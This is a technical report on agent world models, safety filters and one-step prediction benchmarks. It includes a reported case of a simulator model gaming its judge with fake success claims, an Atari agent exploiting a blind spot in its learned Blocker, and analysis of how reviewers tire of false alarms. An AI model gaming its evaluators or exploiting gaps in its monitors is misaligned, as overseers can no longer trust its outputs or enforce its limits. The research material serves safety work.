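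The training data came from about 14,000 recorded steps on the simulated websites of WebArena, a standard test for web agents. When the agent runs, WMA predicts a description of what each candidate action would do, a value model scores each description, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

On 200 WebArena tasks, the agent succeeded 22% of the time when the value model was given predicted descriptions of changes. With predicted full pages it succeeded 14.5% of the time, which was worse than with no forecast (18%). In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless train a much larger model to write the whole accessibility tree, because they want it to stand in for a web server over many steps, and the agent needs page elements to click on.

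When Chae and colleagues examined 50 faulty prose predictions, 24% were true but too vague to be useful, and 42% described things that would not be there, such as products the shop doesn't sell. One possible cause is that WMA's world model receives the user's instruction, which can bias it towards predicting the page the user hopes for. For this reason, Dreamer 4 makes its forecasts without the goal. The prompt for WebDreamer's world model also omits the goal.

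### Qwen-AgentWorld: one model for seven environments

WebDreamer and WMA adapt general models to web pages. The Qwen Team instead trained a model from an early stage to predict seven kinds of environment: tool calls, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsing and desktop operating systems. The model represents all of them, including screens, as text. The training data contain more than 10 million recorded interactions from the team's own machines, public recordings such as terminal sessions, and earlier agent training. Training has three stages.

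The first is ordinary next-token prediction on the recordings, mixed with texts on law, medicine, industrial control and other fields, since a model would struggle to imitate a hospital's computer system without knowing some medicine. Like Chae and colleagues, the team found that much of what an environment returns contains no new information, so they measured the overlap in words between each action and its reply. They counted only 5% of the tokens in the loss when a tool merely echoed its input, but all of them when it returned the contents of a file.

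In the second stage, the model learns to reason before it predicts. It considers what the action is meant to do, what the state was, and what form the reply should take. A general reasoning model wrote three attempts at each example, and a judge kept the best one if it was good enough. This left 7,094 examples.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. A language-model judge compares each prediction with the real reply and scores it from 1 to 5 on each of format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, for a total reward of 5 to 25. Some examples also have a program that checks the prediction and awards 25 or 0. The team combined the judge's scores and the program's in a nine-to-one ratio.

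The team needed the program partly because the model learned to sway the judge by inserting claims into its predicted output that the operation had completed successfully with every field correct. This is an especially serious flaw in a model used to check actions. To counter it, the team used the hard checks, gave the judge stricter instructions, and showed it only the predicted reply, without the reasoning.

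The scoring rules create a subtler problem for previews. They require an exact match for text that follows from the history, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written. Text about things that were there before the agent started need only be plausible, because no model could know which version of a compiler a particular machine has. This is a fair way to grade a simulator, but a model trained this way can get full marks for inventing a fact that a preview needs to get right, such as whether the archive server already holds a copy of the logs. The Qwen Team found that their simulations got worse when the prompt described the initial state in too little detail. For a preview, somebody therefore has to look up the facts that matter and put them in the prompt.

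Long and colleagues add to the prompt a package of rules and sample replies that they reconstruct from earlier sessions in the same environment. The package includes an instruction to use it only for behaviour and format, and a warning that the file names and values in it belong to other sessions.

### Code World Model: learning from program runs

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) trains a 32-billion-parameter model to predict what a line of code will do to the variables, as a programmer usually can. The team ran Python functions and recorded the local variables before and after each line, producing traces of more than 120 million functions. In agent terms, the line of code is the action and the variables are the observation. The trace format abbreviates unchanged values, much as WMA does for web pages.

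The traces leave out global variables and everything outside the program. Take three lines from a clean-up script:

```
size = os.path.getsize(path)
os.remove(path)
freed = freed + size
```

The first line sets `size`, the second deletes the file, and the third increases `freed`. Deleting the file changes nothing in the trace, so a model trained only on traces could predict every variable in the script without predicting that the logs would be gone.

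The team's other large data set partly makes up for this. It holds 3 million runs in which an agent edits files and executes commands in real code repositories, so a later command can show what an earlier one did. About 45% of the runs start from a bug that the team planted, and the rest start from real issues. The team kept the runs in which the agent failed because a world model has to learn what failure looks like. They trained the model to predict the agent's actions as well as the environment's responses, so Code World Model can serve as both planner and predictor.

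### When the reply carries no news

Predicting the next observation works least well in software engineering. When a coding agent edits a file, the tool returns the same confirmation whether or not the edit fixes the bug. Yu (2026), in *Predict the Product, Not the Observation*, concludes that a world model for coding should forecast whether the code will pass the official tests and how the finished program will behave on screen. During training, Yu's method, PreVision, inserts forecasts that have been verified against the real result into the agent's reasoning at key decision points. The agent learns to make such forecasts itself and act on them, and it completed more tasks than an agent trained without them. In this report's terms, PreVision is close to an outcome predictor inside the planner.

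Coding agents that can run local tests still need to predict the effects of their changes. *ANTE* (2026), which trains coding agents to forecast the result of each command, describes a patch to the web framework Django that passed all its target tests but broke logins for sites with custom user accounts. The agent tried to run the login tests, could not get them to start, and submitted the patch anyway. *Software World Models* (2026) extends prediction to the other services that a change in one repository will break.

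If the outcome is what counts, it may seem pointless to predict a page or a terminal at all. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) backs that view with a theorem. Let $X$ be everything the predictor receives, and let $\eta_k(X)$ be the probability, given $X$, that candidate $k$ is the right choice. However a system describes the future before choosing, its accuracy cannot exceed

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \eta_k(X)\big],$$

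and an ideal model that maps $X$ straight to a choice already reaches that limit. The reason is simple. The description is computed from $X$, so it contains no evidence that $X$ lacked. No amount of simulation will reveal a backup that nothing in the prompt bears on.

The theorem applies to the best possible predictor, though, and real predictors fall well short of it. When they write out an action's consequences, they can use knowledge that they miss when they judge the action directly. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation from WebDreamer and had the scoring model judge the actions alone, most of the benefit disappeared. WMA also did better with its forecasts than without them. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (November 2026), a world model writes the next observation for each candidate action, and a trained critic uses it to estimate the chance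 of success.

### Testing, training and previewing

Emulated environments have three uses, and they differ in how much a wrong reply matters.

One use of this emulation is to test an agent. ToolEmu, a system by Ruan and colleagues, has a language model emulate the tools that an agent calls, to expose risky behaviour before the agent has access to the real ones. The simulation instruction in a *Qwen-AgentWorld* prompt could serve the same purpose. A tester could specify that the archive server accepts the logs and drops the connection halfway through, and then watch whether the agent deletes the originals. People need to check emulated failures before they count them against the agent, because the emulator may be at fault. This would be the case if the real copying tool would have reported the broken connection and the emulated one did not.

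Another use is to train an agent. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues for doing this when real actions are expensive, as with robots or scientific experiments. The Qwen Team had their model generate 4,000 practice environments from a small pool of real recordings. They also used it to make practice harder than real use, with tools that sometimes fail or return incomplete answers, and to invent worlds of false facts, so that an agent learning to search could not answer from memory. Agents trained in such an invented world did better on a search test than agents trained with a live search engine. The simulation does not have to be fully accurate for training. Fang and colleagues accept that their world model will produce some web pages that could not exist, because the agent is learning how to act and does not need to memorize the pages.

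The third and most demanding use is to preview an action before it runs. *Computer-Using World Model*, which predicts the next screen of desktop software, explains that this is worth attempting even when the software is fully predictable, because an agent can't try an action in the real program and then go back and choose another. But a preview has to be accurate for the particular server and logs involved, not just typical of servers. Inventing an archive server, which does no harm in training, could lead an agent that relies on the preview to delete the only copy of the logs.

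## How do safety filters and catastrophe classifiers decide which actions to block?

A safety filter or catastrophe classifier needs a rule that turns a forecast of an action's effects into a decision to run, replace or refuse the action. Most such rules come from reinforcement learning and control engineering, where a robot that learns by trial and error can damage itself or anything nearby. Some rules estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure, while others check whether the agent would still have a safe way out afterward.

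### The safety critic

A safety critic is an outcome predictor for failure. It estimates $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the probability that the agent ever reaches a failure state if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the state at step $t$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and let the episode end at the first failure. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, write the critic's recursive equation as

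$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q^\pi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

If the agent has already failed, the risk is 1. Otherwise, it is the discounted average of the risk one step later, over the states the environment may produce and the actions $\pi$ may then choose. The discount $\gamma$ makes distant failures count for less, and with $\gamma = 1$ the risk is exactly the probability of ever failing. A neural network learns this function from recorded transitions, as training adjusts its weights until the two sides of the equation roughly agree. Training requires records with the failures labeled, but it doesn't require a world model.

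The filter compares the critic's estimate with a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } Q^\pi(s,a) \le \varepsilon,\\ \text{a safer action, or none} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The estimate depends on $\pi$ as well as on the action. Suppose the planner proposes to move the old logs to a temporary folder that the server empties at midnight. The move itself loses nothing. If the planner then copies the folder to the archive in time only 60% of the time, the action's risk is 0.4. If a backup program takes over after the move and succeeds 99% of the time, the risk is 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the filter blocks the move in the first case and allows it in the second, although the server and the command are the same. A critic fitted to one planner's behaviour can therefore give wrong estimates after a new version of the planner replaces it.

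Discounting can also cause a filter to miss delayed harms. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure that is certain to occur 1,000 steps later counts as only $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$. Under any practical threshold, the filter would allow a deletion that causes an audit to fail months later.

### Penalties and vetoes

Deep reinforcement learning agents can forget disasters that they have learned to avoid. Once an agent stops driving off the cliff, falls disappear from its recent experience, and further training erodes what the network learned from them. To counter this, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, train a second network, the fear model $F$, to estimate the probability that a catastrophe is at most $k$ steps away. Half of its training examples are states from just before past catastrophes, which it keeps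 permanently, and half are safe states. The agent's learning target then becomes

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $Q$ is now the ordinary estimate of future reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear.

The choice of $k$ matters because a classifier can be perfectly accurate about imminent catastrophes and still be useless if it fires too late. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the fear model on some bad runs fired exactly five moves before the pole fell, when no move could keep it up. Lipton and colleagues settled on a $k$ of 20 moves.

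Their agents stopped dying in a simple hill-climbing game and died less often in the Atari game Asteroids. In Seaquest, they scored more points but died about as often as before. In this design, fear is only a penalty, so enough reward can outweigh it.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, instead had a person watch an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and block each catastrophic action before it took effect. A neural network, the Blocker, learned to imitate those decisions and then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers defined a catastrophe as entering a zone at the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. They set the Blocker's threshold low so that it would miss as few catastrophic actions as possible, and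 accepted the false alarms that resulted.

After the Blocker took over, no catastrophes occurred in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Agents that received heavy penalties but no blocking never completely stopped causing catastrophes. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, which is a good reason to keep the Blocker in place after training.

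In Road Runner, the Blocker cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but an earlier version had failed badly. A player who dies at the right moment on the first level can repeat it and collect more points than the harder second level offers. The earlier Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed this because the position looked unlike the others on the screen, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent found the Blocker's mistake through trial-and-error search for reward, without aiming to deceive it. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker let through a twentieth as many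 deaths.

A change of course at the last moment could prevent all of these catastrophes, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Refusing a delete command is just as easy, but recognizing which one to refuse takes knowledge of what the company will need later.

### Replacing a risky action

Thananjeyan and colleagues use two policies. The task policy is trained to maximize reward, and when the critic scores its proposal above the threshold, a recovery policy trained to minimize the critic's estimate acts instead. They fit the critic to the behaviour of both policies, so its estimates apply to the combined system. They also train the task policy as if its own proposal had produced the outcome, even when the recovery policy acted instead. Without this step, the task policy rarely completed a task, probably because it never learned that its risky proposals made no progress.

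The ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation, and 3 times better on a surgical robot steering around obstacles. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, which means the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic's warning could also be used to call for human help.

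The critic can also be wrong, and an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, bias it upwards by adding a term to its training loss:

$$\alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{records}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)]\big).$$

Minimizing this term raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy is likely to choose and lowers it for actions in the records. An action that the policy is likely to choose but has rarely tried therefore has a high estimated risk until experience shows that it is safe. The agent redraws its action up to 100 times until one falls below the risk threshold. If none does, it executes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk.

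This reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure, but they still saw quite a few failures with the permitted rate set to zero, mainly because the critic is inaccurate early in training. Because of the last-resort rule, this filter never blocks every action. That suits a walking robot, which has to do something when it is about to fall, but an agent on a server can usually leave the files alone and ask.

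### Requiring a way back

Control engineers often want more than a low estimated risk. The predictive safety filter, which Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced for learning agents, passes an action only if it can find a safe plan that begins with it. Given a proposed action $a$ and a model $\hat f$ of the system, the simplified version solves

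$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \|a - u_0\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1} = \hat f(s_i,u_i),\quad s_i \in \mathcal{X},\quad (s_i,u_i) \in \mathcal{Z},\quad s_N \in \mathcal{T}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the current state and $u_0, \ldots, u_{N-1}$ is the plan, in which each action must also stay within set limits. $\mathcal{X}$ contains the permitted states, $\mathcal{Z}$ the situations in which the model is trustworthy, and $\mathcal{T}$ the states from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If a safe plan can start with $a$, the filter executes $a$ unchanged. Otherwise, it executes the action closest to $a$ that can start a safe plan.

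The protection extends beyond $N$ steps because every plan ends in the refuge. If the filter finds a plan now but fails to find a new one after the next step, it can follow the rest of the old plan to the refuge, where the known controller takes over. On the server, the filter would allow the agent to compress the logs and copy them to the archive, because commands exist that restore the original arrangement. It would block deleting the only copy, because no sequence of commands can restore the records.

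So far the argument assumes a perfect model. For an uncertain one, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits as the plan reaches further ahead, by a fraction

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the margin and $\rho$ describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. They demonstrate the filter on a simulated pendulum that has to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With their values of $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the limits are 38% tighter by the end of a 20-step plan. The pendulum learned the swing in eight attempts and never broke a limit, while the same learning method without the filter did.

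The general guarantee is that, with at least a chosen probability $p$, the system stays within its limits at every future step. It holds on four conditions:

- A refuge and its controller must be known.
- Feedback must be able to pull the system back towards a plan after small deviations.
- The filter must find a safe plan at the start.
- The model's error must stay within a small enough bound, with probability $p$, at every step the system will ever take.

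A learned model most obviously breaks the last condition. Tests on held-out data measure its error only in situations like the recorded ones and don't limit its error elsewhere. The filter may then approve an action because of a backup plan that works only in the model, such as restoring the logs from an archive server that the company has switched off. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from the model assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second optimization problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to where the original filter works.

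Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, try to rebuild the guarantee on an ensemble of neural networks. Every step of the backup plan has to stay where the networks agree, which they measure as

$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{noise} + \text{disagreement}},$$

using variances and averaging over the components of the state. If each of the five networks in the earlier clean-up example predicts a spread of 10 GB, the familiar log deletion scores $100/(100+2) = 0.98$ and the unfamiliar snapshot command scores $100/(100+37{,}720) = 0.003$. A filter that requires 0.9 could build a backup plan on the log deletion but not on the snapshot command.

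Their proof still assumes that the model is unbiased wherever the networks agree, and it uses constants describing how sharply the real system can change, which engineers seldom know. The version they tested on a simulated pendulum, cart with a pole, and drone omits some of what the proof requires, and they acknowledge that this breaks the formal guarantee. The experiments are still good evidence for the filter on these three simulated machines, where it caused fewer violations than an earlier neural filter that had no check on certainty, at about the same reward.

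### Filtering in a world model's latent space

Nobody can write down equations for how sweets slide out of an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore build the filter inside a learned world model and work with its latent code $z$. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled images, gives a negative score to codes that show a failure. The filter then learns a value for every code:

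$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The minimum keeps the worst moment along the way, so a later recovery cannot cancel a spill. The maximum assumes that the robot acts as well as it can to avoid failure from now on. A negative value $V$ therefore means that the robot will fail whatever it does. In one simulated sequence, the classifier flagged failure at step 28, when two blocks had fallen over, but $V$ had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. A safety policy that maximizes $V$ takes over when the value after a proposed action falls to a small positive threshold.

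The accuracy of the latent filter is limited by the accuracy of its world model. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data from a car that never turned right, the filter wrongly classified as unsafe every state from which the car could escape only by turning right. The opposite mistake, classifying something unsafe as safe, is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the world model had no data on cars entering a forbidden region. The model predicted that the car would drive in and then jump to a safe place, so the filter classified driving in as safe.

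UNISafe counts an imagined step as a failure if the model is too uncertain about it, even if the predicted state looks safe. An ensemble measures the uncertainty $u$ of each step, and the safety margin becomes $\min\{\ell(z), \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$, where $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is therefore negative whenever $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$. UNISafe sets $\epsilon$ with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recordings held back from training. It ensures that, with a chosen probability, nearly all steps of a new recording from the same source stay below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar behaviour but not the number of missed dangers, since the model can be wrong even where it has data.

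Both groups tested their filters on a simulated robot arm that has to take a block from among others without knocking any down.

| Test | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, 50 runs | None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| | Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| | Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| | Latent filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |
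| Seo and colleagues, 1,000 runs | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| | Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| | Latent filter with uncertainty (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |

In the smaller test, the latent filter and the more lenient critic differ by only four failed runs. Halving the critic's threshold had a clearer effect, since the robot then failed to finish most of its runs. In the larger test, treating uncertainty as danger cut failures by a third compared with the plain latent filter, but the filter overrode 38% of actions instead of 7%. A failure rate of one in five would also be too high for almost anything people call a catastrophe.

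Tests on real robots gave similar results. Nakamura and colleagues had a robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles. For a policy that had learned to grasp the bag by the wrong end, their filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 64%. The filter barely interfered with a good policy. In Jenga, the game of pulling blocks from a tower, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences that had toppled the tower. UNISafe prevented more of these collapses than the plain filter did.

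These filters fix the definition of failure during training. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets the user define failure after the robot is deployed, by supplying an image of what must not happen. It treats latent states that are similar enough to the image as failures, so the user can change the rules without changing the world model.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is catastrophic, and that a filter flags 95% of the catastrophic actions and 2% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are catastrophic. The filter catches 95 of them and misses 5. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless actions, which makes 1,998 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

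$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}998} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The filter is still worth having, because the actions it passes carry a risk of about 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. But someone has to review 2,093 alarms, which takes 35 hours at a minute each, and a reviewer who sees 21 false alarms for every real one may start approving them out of habit. Better recall would barely help, since only 4.8% of the alarms would be real even if the filter caught all 100 catastrophes. For half of the alarms to be real at 95% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to below 0.1%.

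How much false alarms matter depends on what the agent does in response. A robot arm that pauses or tilts a block more gently loses only a second, so a filter can reasonably intervene in a third of its actions. A false alarm matters much more if the agent interrupts a person. The 95% recall also holds only for the kind of catastrophe on which it was measured. The Road Runner agent found a kind that its Blocker had not been trained on, and recall for that kind was close to zero.

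### Labels for events that must never happen

A catastrophe classifier needs examples of catastrophes to learn from. Bharadhwaj and colleagues get these examples by letting their agents fail some of the time, which is tolerable in a simulator.

Human intervention supplies labels without the event itself, because the person marks the action as catastrophic and stops it. The trouble is the time this takes. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

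$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

the time to judge one action, multiplied by the number of actions seen per catastrophic one and by the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and at that ratio the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The safer the agent already is, the more each new label costs. With 1 catastrophic action in 1,000 and a minute to judge each action, 120 examples would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. *UniIntervene++* (2026), published in October, tries to relieve the person by training a second agent to decide when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A human can still take over as a last resort.

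Developers can often collect examples of failure with less effort by causing them on purpose. Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered their agents towards the nearest obstacle, and found that 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance on a task for which they had originally supplied 20,000. Nakamura and colleagues spilled sweets on a table 150 times. A company could likewise run destructive clean-ups on a copy of its server. The copy would show which files disappear but not whether an auditor would object, so a person who knows the company's obligations would still have to decide which losses count as failures.

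A filter can partly make up for missing failure labels by treating unfamiliar states as unsafe. Seo and colleagues trained a filter for a simulated car only on 1,000 safe drives, and model uncertainty alone separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 94%. In the harder block task, a filter trained only on successes still failed in 28% of runs, compared with 20% for one also trained on failures. Saunders and colleagues hoped that an agent with a good enough world model could recognize a catastrophic action without anyone having tried it, as chemists avoid exposure to certain chemicals even if nobody has ever been exposed to them.

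Labels are also needed to measure how well a filter works. A filter that catches 97% of catastrophes has about a 5% chance of catching 100 staged ones in a row, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$, so a perfect score on 100 tests is weak evidence for anything better than 97%. To support a claim of 99.9% with the same confidence, the filter would have to catch about 3,000 in a row, and the staged catastrophes would have to resemble real ones.

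## How accurately do current models predict the effect of one action?

Few labelled examples of catastrophes exist, but anyone can label the immediate effect of an ordinary action by running the action and recording what happens. To measure one-step accuracy, researchers hide the recorded result from a model, then compare the model's forecast with it. Scores published since 2024 range from 0% to 99.9%. Much of that range is due to differences in model quality and in the complexity of the environments. The rest is due to what researchers counted as a correct forecast and how many of their test actions changed anything.

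### GPT-4 in text games

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurements of how accurately language models predict an action's effect. Their benchmark, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 recorded transitions from 31 small text games about science and everyday tasks, and they tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. The model received the complete game state as structured text, the action and usually the game's rules, and had to produce the next state.

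The benchmark separates an action's direct effect from what the environment then does by itself. For example, turning on a tap directly changes the tap, and the cup in the sink then fills with water. When something changed, GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of the direct effects and 49.7% of the follow-on effects correctly. When it had to predict both together, its best score was 59.9%, and it tended to predict the direct effect and assume that everything else would stay the same. On the server, a model making this error would predict the freed disk space but not that the monitoring program crashes because its log file is gone.

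GPT-4 was more accurate when nothing changed. With rules written by people, it scored 63.5% on unchanged cases and 59.9% on changed ones when it wrote out the whole state. The gap was wider when it wrote only the differences, with scores of 73.9% and 51.6%. Without any rules, it got fewer than a quarter of the follow-on changes right. Its errors were concentrated in properties that require arithmetic or background knowledge, such as temperatures and camera settings.

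GPT-4 was better at judging a result than forecasting it. Given the true next state, it correctly worked out the score and whether the game was over in 92.1% of cases when the prompt included the rules and 61.5% when it didn't. Four of the researchers tried the forecasting task on a sample from the five games where GPT-4 did worst, and got 80% right compared with GPT-4's 49%. This shows that people can do the task, but the choice of games exaggerates how much better they are than GPT-4 in general.

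In the same year, before building WMA, Chae and colleagues showed several language models a web page, an action and two candidates for the next page. The models picked the right candidate only slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

### When "nothing changes" is a winning answer

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, used reinforcement learning to train a model of only 1.5 billion parameters on the same games, rewarding it for accurate predictions. It scored 63.2% overall, close to GPT-4's 64.8%. The two models' scores differ much more when changed and unchanged cases are reported separately.

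The reported averages imply that about 41% of the test transitions changed something. From that one can work out the score of a program that always returns the old state, and the scores all three would get if only one action in ten changed anything:

| Predictor | Changed cases | Unchanged cases | Overall, 41% changed | Overall, 10% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "nothing changes" | 0% | 100% | 59% | 90% |
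| Wu and colleagues' small model | 33.8% | 83.7% | 63.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 | 51.6% | 73.9% | 64.8% | 71.7% |

When one case in ten involves a change, the ranking reverses. The program that always predicts no change comes first, and GPT-4, the best of the three at predicting changes, comes last. Training can also raise a model's overall accuracy mostly by improving its predictions for unchanged cases. Reinforcement learning raised the small model's overall accuracy by 30 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and about 26 of those points came from unchanged cases. The table also slightly favors the small model, because GPT-4's 51.6% comes from the format in which it wrote only differences.

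The same problem arises within a single forecast, as with web pages that stay mostly the same after a click. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin, 2026) demonstrates this with Scratch, a programming system in which people build games out of blocks. A Scratch project can run again under identical conditions, so replaying the program gives the correct answer to every test question.

In Lin's example, the player moves a basket to catch falling apples. The game's state has 496 fields. One press of the right arrow changes six of them, because the basket moves and touches an apple, which raises the score and sets off other changes. A program that copies the old state gets the other 490 fields right, or 98.8%. A model that has learned "right arrow adds 40" also scores 98.8%. It predicts that the basket moves from 208 to 248, but the edge of the stage stops the basket at 240.

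Lin's remedy is to grade only the changes, using the $F_1$ score, which combines the precision $P$ and the recall $R$ of the predicted changes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a prediction only has to name the right field, the model that moved the basket too far has $P = 1$ and $R = 1/6$, so $F_1 = 28.6\%$. Under Lin's main measure, the value must also be right, and both this model and the copying program score zero.

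Lin tested seven recent models, showing them the state but not the program. On small synthetic projects, Anthropic's Opus-5 scored 30.0%, Kimi-K3 27.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 14.0%, and the other four scored 5% or less. On changes in real projects made by Scratch users, all seven scored zero. The copying program got 91.4% of all fields right on synthetic tests that covered several actions.

The scores are low partly because the prompt left out the program, which contains rules such as starting a new level at the tenth catch. When Lin added the program to the prompt, every model gained between 22 and 52 points, and GPT-5.6-Sol moved from third place to first with 55.4%. Running the program gives 100%, so where a script can run safely on a copy of the server, running it there is better than asking a model what the script would do. The synthetic scores come from only 17 changed cases, so small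 differences between models mean little. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

Accuracy on unchanged cases shows what kind of mistakes a model makes. One of the seven got all 50 unchanged cases right and none of the changed ones, as the copying program would. GPT-5.6-Sol did the same with its reasoning switched off. Kimi-K3, by contrast, wrongly predicted a change in more than half of the unchanged cases. If used to check an agent's actions, the copying program would miss every deletion, and a model like Kimi-K3 would raise many false alarms.

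A benchmark can expose both faults if it reports changed and unchanged cases separately, alongside the score of a program that copies the old state. Separate scores for identifying a changed field and for computing its new value also help, because a forecast that the archive folder will change may be enough to make someone check it, even if the predicted number of files is wrong.

The models also did poorly when asked about a single event instead of the whole state. Lin gave them 120 cases; in half of them, a particular event occurred after a series of actions, and in the other half it did not. Every model scored within 2.5 points of the 50% it would have scored by always answering no. Outcome predictors have an easier task in principle, but a language model prompted to act as one may still do no better than chance.

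*Qwen-AgentWorld* excludes phone, web and desktop steps from its training data if the screen did not change, which usually happened because the system was slow. Training on these steps would teach the model to repeat the old screen whatever the action. Excluding them seems sensible, but a model that rarely sees an action have no effect may learn to expect every click to work.

### Training on the environment's own transitions

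The highest scores come from models trained in the environment they are tested in. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned models in five text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), school science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop), and replies from software tools (StableToolBench). GPT-4o generated the training data for the first four by acting in them, producing 40,000 episodes for each of the first three and 70,000 for the shop, including failed episodes. The training data for the tools were 160,000 public examples.

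A forecast counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly and also said correctly whether the task was now complete.

| Exact matches | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | Tool replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

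A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters beat a far larger general one in every environment, but this may reflect familiarity with how replies are worded rather than better knowledge of household chores. Three examples in the prompt raised GPT-5's score on TextWorld from 9% to 44%, probably by showing it how the game words its replies, since three examples can hardly teach a model how a text adventure works. Li and colleagues call exact match a conservative lower bound for TextWorld because several sentences can describe the same state.

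Wording matters even more for the tools. None of the prompted models matched a single tool reply exactly, so Li and colleagues also measured how many words the predicted and real replies had in common, again as an $F_1$ score. The fine-tuned model scored 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13%. Training clearly helped, but neither measure separates improvement in predicting effects from improvement in phrasing them.

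The near-perfect results also depended on the information the model had at the start. In the household and science environments, the world model received a full description of the initial state, which can include things the agent has not seen, such as the contents of a closed drawer. In TextWorld, it received no complete description. In the shop, much of the state was hidden, and a model without information about the catalogue cannot reliably predict which products a search will return. The server with the full disk falls somewhere between the household and the shop. A model could learn the fixed effect of a delete command from recorded sessions, but it could not learn from them whether another copy of the logs exists.

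### Scoring facts instead of wording

Comparing words can also misjudge a forecast, as *MEMWM* (2026) shows with a 22-word description of a kitchen. Rewording the description without changing its meaning reduces the exact-match score to zero. Changing "clean" to "dirty" for the mug makes the forecast wrong about the one fact a dishwashing agent needs, but word overlap stays at about 95% because 21 of the 22 words are unchanged.

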